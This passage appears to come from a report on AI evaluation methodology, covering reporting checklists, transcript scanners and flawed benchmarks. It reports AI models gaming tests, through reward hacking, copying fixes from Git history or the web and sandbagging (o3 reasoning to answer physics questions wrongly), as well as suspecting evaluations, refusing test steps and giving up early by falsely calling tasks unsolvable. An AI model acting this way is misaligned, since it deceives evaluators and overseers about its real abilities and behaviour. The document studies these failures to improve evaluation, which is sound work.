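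It is hard to decide how much to disclose about elicitation methods and the detailed results of attacks on safeguards, and the International Network has not settled this. UK AISI reports that the Network's February list of open questions included what information evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be. The Network noted that the tension is smaller for harmless abilities, such as those most public benchmarks measure.

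### Whether checklists change reports

Animal research offers the best evidence on whether a reporting checklist works. Many journals endorsed the ARRIVE guidelines, a checklist for papers on animal experiments, but authors often left out information on the checklist. Hair and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal requested a completed checklist for about half of 1,689 submitted manuscripts and handled the rest as usual. Trained assessors then compared the accepted papers with the guidelines.

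No paper in either group complied fully. Full compliance is a harsh standard, but only one individual item clearly improved. The share of papers describing how the animals were housed and cared for rose from 52% to 74%. Asking authors to fill in a form evidently did little to change what they wrote in the paper. Hair and colleagues suggested that stricter editorial policies, or a focus on a few important items, might work better.

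AI companies face even less pressure than the authors in the ARRIVE trial did, because they publish their own reports and no editor can reject them. But the ARRIVE checklist was a separate form, whereas STREAM's scores are based on the text of the report, and outsiders can calculate and publish them. A company might care more about a public comparison with its competitors than a biologist cares about a form.

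The evidence on AI is much weaker. The study of the three reports can't show whether STREAM had any effect, because the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but that trend could have other causes, including the EU Code and pressure from governments. McCaslin and colleagues describe the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, as perhaps the most successful example in the field. But ARRIVE was also widely adopted, so wide adoption alone doesn't show that a checklist improves reporting.

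Researchers could run a better test without an experiment. Version 1 of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so they could score the ChemBio and cybersecurity sections of the same companies' reports from before and after August 2025, using equivalent criteria for both. If the ChemBio sections improved much more, the standard is a likely cause. If both improved equally, the companies probably became more open for some other reason.

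### Complete reports of flawed tests

STREAM covers only reporting, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using its marks to judge whether a model is safe. Even their own example of a good answer on uncertainty seems to understate it. The example gives a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example gives the standard deviation of the scores as 8.2 points. Variation between ten such runs would alone produce an interval of about this width (1.96 × 8.2/√10 is about 5 points in each direction), so the interval apparently leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions, as in a third example, and the questions varied moderately in difficulty (a between-item variance of 0.12), an interval that also accounted for the choice of questions would run from about 36% to 58%.

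Both intervals would earn full credit, because the evaluator may choose the measure of uncertainty. But if the company had decided that a score below 55% rules out a dangerous ability, only the narrow interval would lie entirely below the threshold. A reader with some training in statistics could notice the difference from the number of runs and questions, but most readers would see only that the report contains a confidence interval.

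The o3 report shows how an accurate, openly described result can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, and stated that it had used the version in which the model selects a single answer. Readers would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which requires finding all the correct statements, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so they could not distinguish the two models.

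OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that its method differed from the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. Disclosing the format was still useful because it gave specialists a reason to suspect a ceiling, but somebody had to run the models again on a better test to find out whether there was one.

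## Recognising spurious results

SecureBio had to test o3 and o1 again to discover that their tie on the virology test was misleading. Evaluators can rarely repeat a whole evaluation on a better test, so they usually look for spurious results in the scores, earlier results and transcripts they already have. A result is spurious if the score is too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

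### Scores that look wrong

An unexpected score is often the first sign that a result is spurious. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which models scored lower than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that models had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so the score partly reflected refusals.

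The pattern of results can be suspicious even when the overall score looks plausible. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that succeeded in unusually few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut, and runs that stopped near a limit, because the tools or the task may be faulty. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones also deserves a closer look. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Tasks of the second kind probably have a wrong answer key.

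All these checks depend on someone expecting a particular range of results, so they miss errors that produce a plausible number. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, about 13 hours, would not have looked odd. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Only reading the transcripts could reveal that some of GPT-5.4's successes came from reward hacking.

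### From reading to scanning

Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of them, many dozens of pages long. Evaluators therefore read a sample and search the rest with scanners, which are programs or language models that look for a particular pattern.

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps, which they illustrate with the refusals in the hacking evaluation:

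| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether anything had made the results of the evaluation invalid |
| 2. Prepare the transcripts | Removed empty and incomplete runs and put 1,247 transcripts from four models in a database |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, then searched for words that suggest a refusal |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether refusals were causing failures |
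| 5. Develop a scanner | Had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals by model, which would also let them rerun the affected tasks |

The keyword search in step 3 looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others because models worded them differently, sometimes without any obvious keyword. Keywords work better for standard error messages such as "command not found", which a simple search will catch every time.

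A scanner based on a language model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it makes mistakes of its own. In early trials, the refusal scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. Scanners also report things that aren't in a transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant passage. They also advise evaluators to revalidate the whole setup after changing the model behind it.

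The scanner's labels almost always matched the researcher's on 400 samples. Its F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998. F1 combines precision (few false alarms) with recall (few missed refusals), and its maximum is 1. The scanner was 99.0% accurate at sorting samples into all four categories.

These results are excellent, with some reservations. One researcher supplied the labels, on the grounds that refusals are relatively objective, so nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and attributes the score to Sonnet 4 in the next. This inconsistency matters given the paper's advice about changing models.

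After reviewing the results, the researchers changed their definition to count a run as an indirect refusal if the model gave up early, claiming that the task was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. The researcher and the scanner had presumably been labelling most of these runs the same way, since their agreement had already reached 99%. The change also affects what the score means, because a model that wrongly calls a task unsolvable may be unwilling to make the effort or may lack the skill. An evaluator who treats every such run as a refusal could overestimate the model's ability.

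### How well people and scanners agree

Kirgis and colleagues studied a harder question, whether a benchmark had unfairly failed an agent. They give four principles for log analysis, their term for studying transcripts. Evaluators should decide which inference they are testing, confirm that the transcripts contain the information they need, check labels against human ones on a held-out set, and relate the labels to outcomes. The last principle can prevent unnecessary corrections. If nearly all the reward hacking occurs in runs that failed anyway, it hasn't raised the score much.

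Which errors matter most depends on what the evaluator is looking for. If it is a rare and serious event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, the scanner should miss as few cases as possible, because a person can easily dismiss false alarms. To estimate how common a behaviour is, the evaluator has to control both misses and false alarms.

In one example, researchers studied the airline part of τ-bench with 13 models. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcripts of failed runs, along with the airline's policy and the answer key. Following a written procedure, the two models flagged a task if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's request, and a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand and judged 25 of the 50 to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous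 instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

After finishing, they discovered that a team at Amazon had already checked the same tasks by hand. This allowed a comparison between two groups of people as well as between people and scanners:

| Checker | Tasks flagged | Agreement with Kirgis and colleagues' manual check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 82% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
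| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (82%). Each team flagged about half of the tasks, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.64. That is respectable, but 82% is far below the 99% for refusals. Deciding whether an instruction is ambiguous takes more judgment than deciding whether a model refused.

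Excluding the 25 flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent reliably solved about 10 tasks both before and after. The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved, and agents had almost never solved the excluded ones reliably. Treating 40% as the agents' real ability in airline service assumes that they would have done as well on repaired versions of the excluded tasks. This is plausible, but rerunning the agents on the repaired tasks would be better evidence.

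The transcripts also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar reliability scores, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation about four times as often. Neither score is wrong, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about this difference.

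### The US institute's search for cheating

CAISI, the NIST center behind AI 800-2, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is built, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automated grader without doing the intended task.

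The definition depends on the evaluator's intent. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that CAISI doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that it was doing something wrong, because an unintended solution distorts the measurement either way. This spares the reviewer one very difficult question, but the reviewer still has to know what the evaluator intended, and evaluators using the same benchmark may have intended different things.

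NIST found successful cheating in 0.3% of transcripts on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and in 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. These figures are lower bounds because reviewers may have missed some cases. An error of 0.3 percentage points is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in most scores, but an error of 4.8 points could easily reverse a ranking.

Averages over many models can also hide which models cheat. NIST reports four cases on Cybench in which a model solved a challenge by finding the answer online. GPT-5 accounted for three, o3 for one, and the other nine models for none. The number of runs varied by model, so the counts are not precisely comparable, but they suggest that correcting for cheating would change some models' scores more than others.

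According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewer models, using simple rules such as flagging any internet search. People then read the flagged runs, removed false alarms and refined the criteria. CAISI used several reviewer models and looked most closely at cases where they disagreed, since these often exposed an unclear rule. The reviewers were much more reliable when given each task's intended solution. Without it, they had difficulty distinguishing unusual but legitimate methods from shortcuts.

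CAISI proposes several remedies:

- **Review:** Evaluators should search transcripts for cheating and describe how they did it. They should share the transcripts themselves where possible.
- **Task design:** They should remove leaked solutions, protect the files used for scoring and add checks that the agent can't see. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and in hacking evaluations it allows only software installation and a list of approved sites.
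- **Instructions:** Prompts should contain all the rules that the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others.
- **Shared specifications:** Benchmark builders should document which tools and internet access a model should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference from their published transcripts.

The advice on instructions came from a mistake in CAISI's prompt for CVE-Bench. The prompt forbade models to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software's source code. A reviewer who applied the old wording literally would have failed runs that CAISI regarded as legitimate. The new wording permits the download, and CAISI found that its updated prompts also reduced false alarms from the scanner.

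According to CAISI, evaluators can discard runs with confirmed cheating if it is rare, or build a check into the scoring that marks such runs as failures if it is common. The choice matters little at a cheating rate of 0.3%, but it can determine the result when cheating is common.

### How GPT-5.4 went from 13 hours to 6

After a model has attempted each task six times, METR checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag some by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. For GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public results on 10 April 2026, these changes reduced the time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

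To get the time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of a task:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert *t* hours, *b* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero, so the chance is 50%.

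Because the curve falls slowly, a modest number of changed scores can move the crossing point a long way. Suppose *b* is 0.6. With a horizon of 13 hours, the model would succeed on about 60% of attempts at an 8-hour task. With a horizon of 6 hours, it would succeed on about 44%. Changing one of the six runs on each such task from a pass to a failure would account for roughly that 16-point difference. METR's data won't fit this example exactly, but the example shows that halving the estimate doesn't require widespread cheating.

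For each of those changes, reviewers first decide whether the model's method was a legitimate, if unexpected, solution. If it wasn't, they may have to decide whether the shortcut produced the pass or the model also did the work properly. They then decide how to count the run.

METR (2026) sets out rules for the first and last of these in its June evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Its standard practice is to mark cheating attempts as failures. METR presumably did the same for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI describes the lower figure as accounting only for successes without reward hacking, which would also be true if METR had discarded the runs that involved it.

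Once reviewers have labelled a run as cheating, anyone would record it as a failure, but the definition of cheating is less exact than this counting rule. A bug is fairly easy to identify, whereas identifying the "expected" constraints depends on how clearly the task states them. It is also difficult to classify a run in which the model tries a shortcut, abandons it and then solves the task honestly. Taken literally, METR's rule makes such a run a failure, while CAISI's figures include only successes that were due to cheating.

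OpenAI argues that readers should be able to see which successes an evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. For GPT-5.4, the public accounts show only how much the result depends on them. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can recalculate the curve. But neither METR's description of the procedure nor OpenAI's summary of the case explains the decision on any individual run, so readers can't judge whether other reviewers would have reached 5 hours or 9.

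Marking a run as a failure also assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Sometimes it could have, and took the shortcut because it was easier. The right figure would be 13 hours if that were true of all the disqualified runs, and about 6 hours if it were true of none. Sampling error makes both figures less certain. Lee notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.4 ranked slightly above that model before the correction and far below it afterwards, but the data could not firmly support either ranking.

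With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count the runs became more important than the measurement itself. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
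| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and both larger figures are well above that.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. This seems right, because following the standard rule and publishing only 11.3 hours would have been consistent but would have given a misleading impression of precision.

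### Models that suspect a test

Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in a model's actions. Evaluation awareness and sandbagging are harder to detect because the evidence is mainly in the model's written reasoning, and evaluation awareness may be present without appearing there.

In Apollo's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even though high scores seemed to threaten its release. According to OpenAI, it scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related test of strategic deception. Scores this high leave almost no room for underperformance, so they are strong evidence that the model answered honestly on these tests. Some doubt remains because 52% of the samples showed signs of awareness, which were absent in the comparison condition.

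The comparison shows that something about the sandbagging scenario prompted the suspicion, but not whether the suspicion changed the answers. The model might have answered honestly anyway, or because it recognised a test of honesty. In the second case, it could still underperform on an ordinary capability test that it believed would have real consequences. Such a test may be hard enough that even an honest model fails half the questions, so a few deliberate failures would be difficult to spot.

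The figure is higher still for Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, if at all. A model that knows it is being tested can still show real capabilities, as a student can in a chemistry exam. Awareness is more damaging in a test of how a model tends to behave, because a model that is trying to appear safe would behave well specifically when it suspects a test.

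An evaluator might compare the model's behaviour in the 96% of cases where it expressed suspicion with its behaviour in the remaining 4%. In a hypothetical test with 500 runs, the second group would contain only 20. If the model behaved well in all 20, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 14% of such cases. Those 20 runs may also involve different kinds of scenario, and the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

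Better evidence would come from running the same tasks with and without the signs that reveal a test, and comparing both how the model behaves and whether it says it suspects a test. Some signs are easy to remove. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. Other signs are harder to remove, because a situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving may look contrived even if it is carefully written.

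Scanners for evaluation awareness are at an early stage. Dubois and colleagues give an example scanner that answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and list words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay" as possible signals. A search for "test" would flag nearly every programming task, because models regularly write about unit tests. Dubois and colleagues consider it an open question how best to detect abstract behaviours such as evaluation awareness, and suggest comparing how often a scanner finds it in evaluations and in real use.

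Transcripts have provided some clear cases of sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite one where o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. In another transcript, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. Without the written reasoning, evaluators would have seen the first case as ignorance and the second as an ordinary correct answer.

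A low rate of detected misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which could be a real improvement. However, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether they have, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

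### Does a scanner replace the expert?

Finding a spurious result used to depend on an experienced person noticing something odd in a transcript. With a scanner, an expert could instead write down what counts as a refusal or a shortcut, and a model would apply that definition to thousands of runs. Others could then inspect the definition, repeat the scan and measure its errors.

The airline tasks partly support this. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of 50 tasks, as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. However, the scanner's errors were more one-sided. It flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list, plus nine others. This makes it useful for choosing what people should read, but poorly suited to deciding which tasks to remove.

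One objection is that scanners get their standard of correctness from the experts whose skill they are meant to replace. In the refusal example, an F1 score of 0.998 means that the scanner reproduced one researcher's labels almost perfectly. If that researcher has a blind spot, a scanner that shares it scores higher, as may have happened with the runs in which models declared a task unsolvable. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, in which a model that evaluates an evaluation must itself be evaluated, and so on without end.

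They reply that imperfect scanners can still be useful, and that looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task of several thousand steps. That is a good answer to the worry that language models are too unreliable to act as scanners. It doesn't fully answer the worry about labels, because a scanner may consistently apply the wrong definition.

Every task that Kirgis and colleagues finally judged to be flawed had been flagged by at least one of their two scanners. But they started from an automated list, so they may have overlooked the same flaws as the scanners. The Amazon list is a fairer test because that team made it separately, and Sonnet 4.5 still found everything on it. Both teams could have missed the same flaws, but that is less likely than one team missing them.

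Evaluators can label some behaviours without relying on anyone's reading of a transcript. CAISI describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. Evaluators could use runs like these to check whether a scanner recognises cheating, including kinds its designer hadn't thought of. The runs would be less useful for judging whether an unusual solution to a solvable task is legitimate.

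Human reviewers are also needed when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that models cheat in 0.3% of 10,000 runs, and that a scanner correctly classifies 99% of both honest and dishonest runs. It will find nearly all of the 30 dishonest runs, but it will also flag about 100 honest ones, so roughly three out of four flags will be wrong. An evaluator who automatically failed every flagged run would introduce more errors than cheating had caused. The scanner reduces the number of runs people have to read from 10,000 to about 130, but reading them takes the same skill as before.

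Scanners are most convincing for explicit behaviours, such as refusals and internet searches, where a short definition covers most cases. They are less useful for deciding whether an instruction was ambiguous or a method went against the intent of a task. METR divides the work along these lines, using automated searches to help choose the runs that need attention and having several people decide whether to change the scores.

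## What the documents cover and what they leave to judgment

For most known failures, the documents tell evaluators to look into the problem but give no test for deciding whether it has occurred. The table compares six of the main documents. R marks a requirement that two assessors would apply the same way, I marks an instruction to check, consider or disclose something, and a dash means that no item addresses the failure.

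*Measuring what Matters* here means the checklist by Bean and colleagues. The METR column covers METR's 2024 guidelines and its current procedure. NIST's draft and the International Network's guide share a column because the guide follows the draft closely. Where two documents share a column, the mark reflects the firmer of the two.

| Failure | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | *Measuring what Matters* | METR | NIST draft and Network guide | STREAM | AEF-1 |
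|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken task | R | I | I | I | I | – |
| Weak grader | I | I | – | I | I | – |
| Answers seen in training | I | R | – | I | – | – |
| Answers within reach during the test | R | – | I | I | – | – |
| Other reward hacking | I | – | I | I | – | – |
| Refusals | – | I | R | I | I | – |
| Under-elicitation | – | – | R | I | I | I |
| Tuning on the test tasks | – | – | R | R | – | – |
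| Degraded model serving | – | – | I | I | – | – |
| Evaluation awareness and sandbagging | – | – | I | I | – | – |
| Too few items or runs | I | I | I | I | I | – |
| Claim wider than the test | I | I | I | I | I | – |
| Evaluator with an interest in the result | – | – | I | – | – | R |

Of the 78 cells, eight contain a requirement, 36 an instruction and 34 a dash. The requirements are narrow:

- **Broken task:** an oracle solver (T.9)
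- **Answers seen in training:** a held-out set
- **Answers within reach:** isolation from the correct answers (T.5)
- **Refusals:** METR's rule for correcting refused tasks
- **Under-elicitation:** METR's minimum computing budget
- **Tuning on the test tasks:** separate tasks for tuning and for the final score
- **Evaluator with an interest:** AEF-1's question about current employment

Another reader might mark some items differently. T.5 and T.10, for example, both forbid a weakness that an assessor may fail to find. T.5 counts as a requirement because two people who had watched an agent open the answers would both fail the benchmark. T.10, on exploitable vulnerabilities, counts as an instruction because the paper that introduced it applied it differently to WebArena and τ-bench.

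No document in the table sets a requirement for six of the failures, including small samples, weak graders, degraded serving and claims that go beyond what was tested. Small samples are among the six partly because the table counts an exact duty to disclose, such as STREAM's, as an instruction. The table leaves out the EU Code and OpenAI's playbook, whose columns would contain almost entirely instructions.

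### The fix in the repository's history

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist reached its current version in August 2025. Failures that became public after that date are a fairer test of the checklist than the ones its authors drew on to write it, although several of these later failures also involve SWE-bench, which the authors had already studied.

Each SWE-bench Verified task gives the agent a copy of a software project from before someone fixed a certain bug. Programmers keep such projects in Git, a system that records every change. In September 2025, it became widely known that some of the copies still contained later changes, including the fix. An agent could list these changes with the command `git log --all` and then copy the fix.

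T.5 covers this failure exactly. The UIUC Kang Lab's form requires the agent to be "completely isolated from any ground truth information", and here the ground truth is the fix. Zhu and colleagues had nevertheless passed SWE-bench Verified on T.5 because, they said, the agent couldn't access the host computer's file system and the correct answer was out of its reach. They may well have been right about the file system, but the answer was in the agent's own copy of the project.

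A careful assessor would have noticed this by testing the isolation, but perhaps not by reading about it. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, self-identified members of the SWE-bench team said they had written code to remove the later history and had believed it was sufficient. An assessor who read the code might have believed so too, but would probably have seen the later changes within minutes of running `git log --all` in a few of the test environments.

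The team had also read many transcripts without noticing the problem. They thought that only recent models used the loophole, possibly because their training had rewarded such shortcuts, and only in a small fraction of runs. People outside the team reported it after seeing agents look up the later changes. An assessor who relied on transcripts from earlier models would therefore have missed the flaw, even though it already existed.

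The team changed the test environments, but the leak remained in some places. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model company Poolside, reports the same kind of leak in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found agents using the leak in SWE-bench Pro, because Cursor's copies of the environments were older than the repair. An assessor would have to apply T.5 to the copy in use, since that copy may fail even if the benchmark's latest version passes.

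### Unstated demands and remembered fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and one of its two main reasons was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required specific implementation details, and 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the task description didn't mention.

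One task came from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a new function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any of the work.

Three checklist items concern such faults, but none of them would reliably have caught this one:

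- T.9 requires an oracle solver. For SWE-bench Verified that is the original human fix, which of course contains `get_annotation` and passes.
- O.d.1 requires someone to verify the tests. OpenAI had already arranged this in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept 500. A careful assessor would have seen this as a good reason to give a pass.
- T.8 requires someone to verify that each task is solvable. This would have exposed the fault if the verifier had written a solution from the description alone and then run the hidden tests. But an assessor could also accept a verifier who had read the task and its fix and judged the task to be fair.

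OpenAI discovered the extent of the problem because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team then checked every problem the engineers flagged. These reviewers could use the model's failures to see where to look, which the reviewers in 2024 mostly could not do.

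OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the fixes in training. The checklist did well here, because Zhu and colleagues had failed SWE-bench Verified the year before on R.3, which calls for measures against contamination. Readers of their score sheet could learn of the risk, but not how serious it was. R.3 concerns what the builders did to prevent contamination, so an assessor can apply it without finding out what any model has memorized.

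OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the memorized detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. A modest number of remembered fixes would therefore have been enough to produce that rise, though this doesn't prove that they did.

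In their discussion of T.10, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for outliers in trial runs, because agents that succeed only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. The printed item mentions only vulnerabilities in the implementation, so someone working from the form alone would miss the most useful part of the advice.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is good evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores.

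### Answers on the open web

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because models had memorized much less of it. None could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But an agent with internet access can copy a fix that is online without having memorized it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for Cursor, used a language model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the Git history.

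T.5 applies again, but this time a careful assessor would have noticed the problem without reading any transcripts, because an agent that can use the web isn't isolated from the answer if the fix is public. Whoever runs the test often decides whether the agent has internet access, so a builder could satisfy T.5 and a later user could still violate it. Cursor measured the problem by scanning transcripts and then repeating the tests with the web and the Git history blocked.

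The repeated tests also show how much a score depends on how tainted runs are treated. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. According to the auditor, 63% of its successes in the original setup had come from retrieving the fix. If Cursor had counted those as failures, the score would have been 0.37 × 87.1, or about 32%. Assuming the model could repeat all its other successes, it must have solved about three quarters of the tasks it had originally looked up without retrieving the fix in the repeated tests. Counting tainted runs as failures, as METR did in its adjustment for GPT-5.4, can therefore understate ability by a wide margin.

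The closed setup may have been slightly too strict, since it also kept agents from reading ordinary documentation online. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For instance, agents cheated more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor also sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark. But it had no commercial reason to publicise that its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

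Some benchmarks need access to the live web. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts online, so by design it fails T.6, which excludes live websites. A careful assessor would recognise the risk that the benchmark's answers are also online, but couldn't list every page that contains them.

When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, it used a blacklist of pages and a scanner to look for unintended solutions. An improved scanner later flagged three more in the best single-agent run and 11 in the multi-agent run. The changelog of the model's system card describes a different correction for each run. Anthropic marked the three single-agent solutions as wrong, which reduced the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the 11 multi-agent solutions, it extended the blacklist and ran the questions again. Eight of the new answers were correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to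 86.57%.

If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the second score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The differences are tiny, but the two scores are no longer strictly comparable. Readers know this only because Anthropic published the changelog, which none of the checklists would have required.

### Three kinds of judgment

Each of these failures had a corresponding item in force by August 2025 that covered it at least in general terms. Evaluators still missed the failures because the items didn't specify how to test for them, or how thoroughly. The items therefore leave three kinds of decision to the evaluator.

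Where a language model grades the answers, O.c.1 calls for "documented or experimental evidence of the judge's accuracy", among other things. It doesn't specify how accurate the judge must be, which depends on what is being measured. Suppose a judge gives the wrong grade to 5% of successes and 5% of failures. Two agents with true success rates of 60% and 50% would score 59% and 50%, so the gap between them would shrink only from 10 points to 9. But if a judge with the same error rates had to detect unauthorised payments, which an agent makes in 1% of its runs, the measured rate would be 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, because the judge would wrongly flag 5% of the runs without such a payment.

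A single pass mark for all judges would therefore be a mistake, but a document could set different ones for different uses, for example by requiring that the judge's error rate be at most a tenth of the rate the evaluator wants to measure. A tenth is somewhat arbitrary, like the 5% level in statistics, but different assessors would apply it the same way. Elicitation is harder to treat this way, because nobody knows how good a result more effort could produce, and UK AISI regards part of the work as a craft.

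According to the points of agreement that UK AISI published for the International Network, evaluators should use methods such as transcript analysis to ensure there are "no significant issues with their results". Whether a reader recognises an issue as significant depends on what they know. GPT-5.2's remark about `edit_only` could easily pass for something an experienced Django programmer would know. It is suspicious only to someone who knows that the task can't be solved without that parameter and that the description doesn't clearly ask for it.

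Some anomalies begin even further from the answer. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test computer, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution. After reading this, anyone could write a rule that installed programs must be older than the fix, but it is much less likely that someone would have thought of it beforehand.

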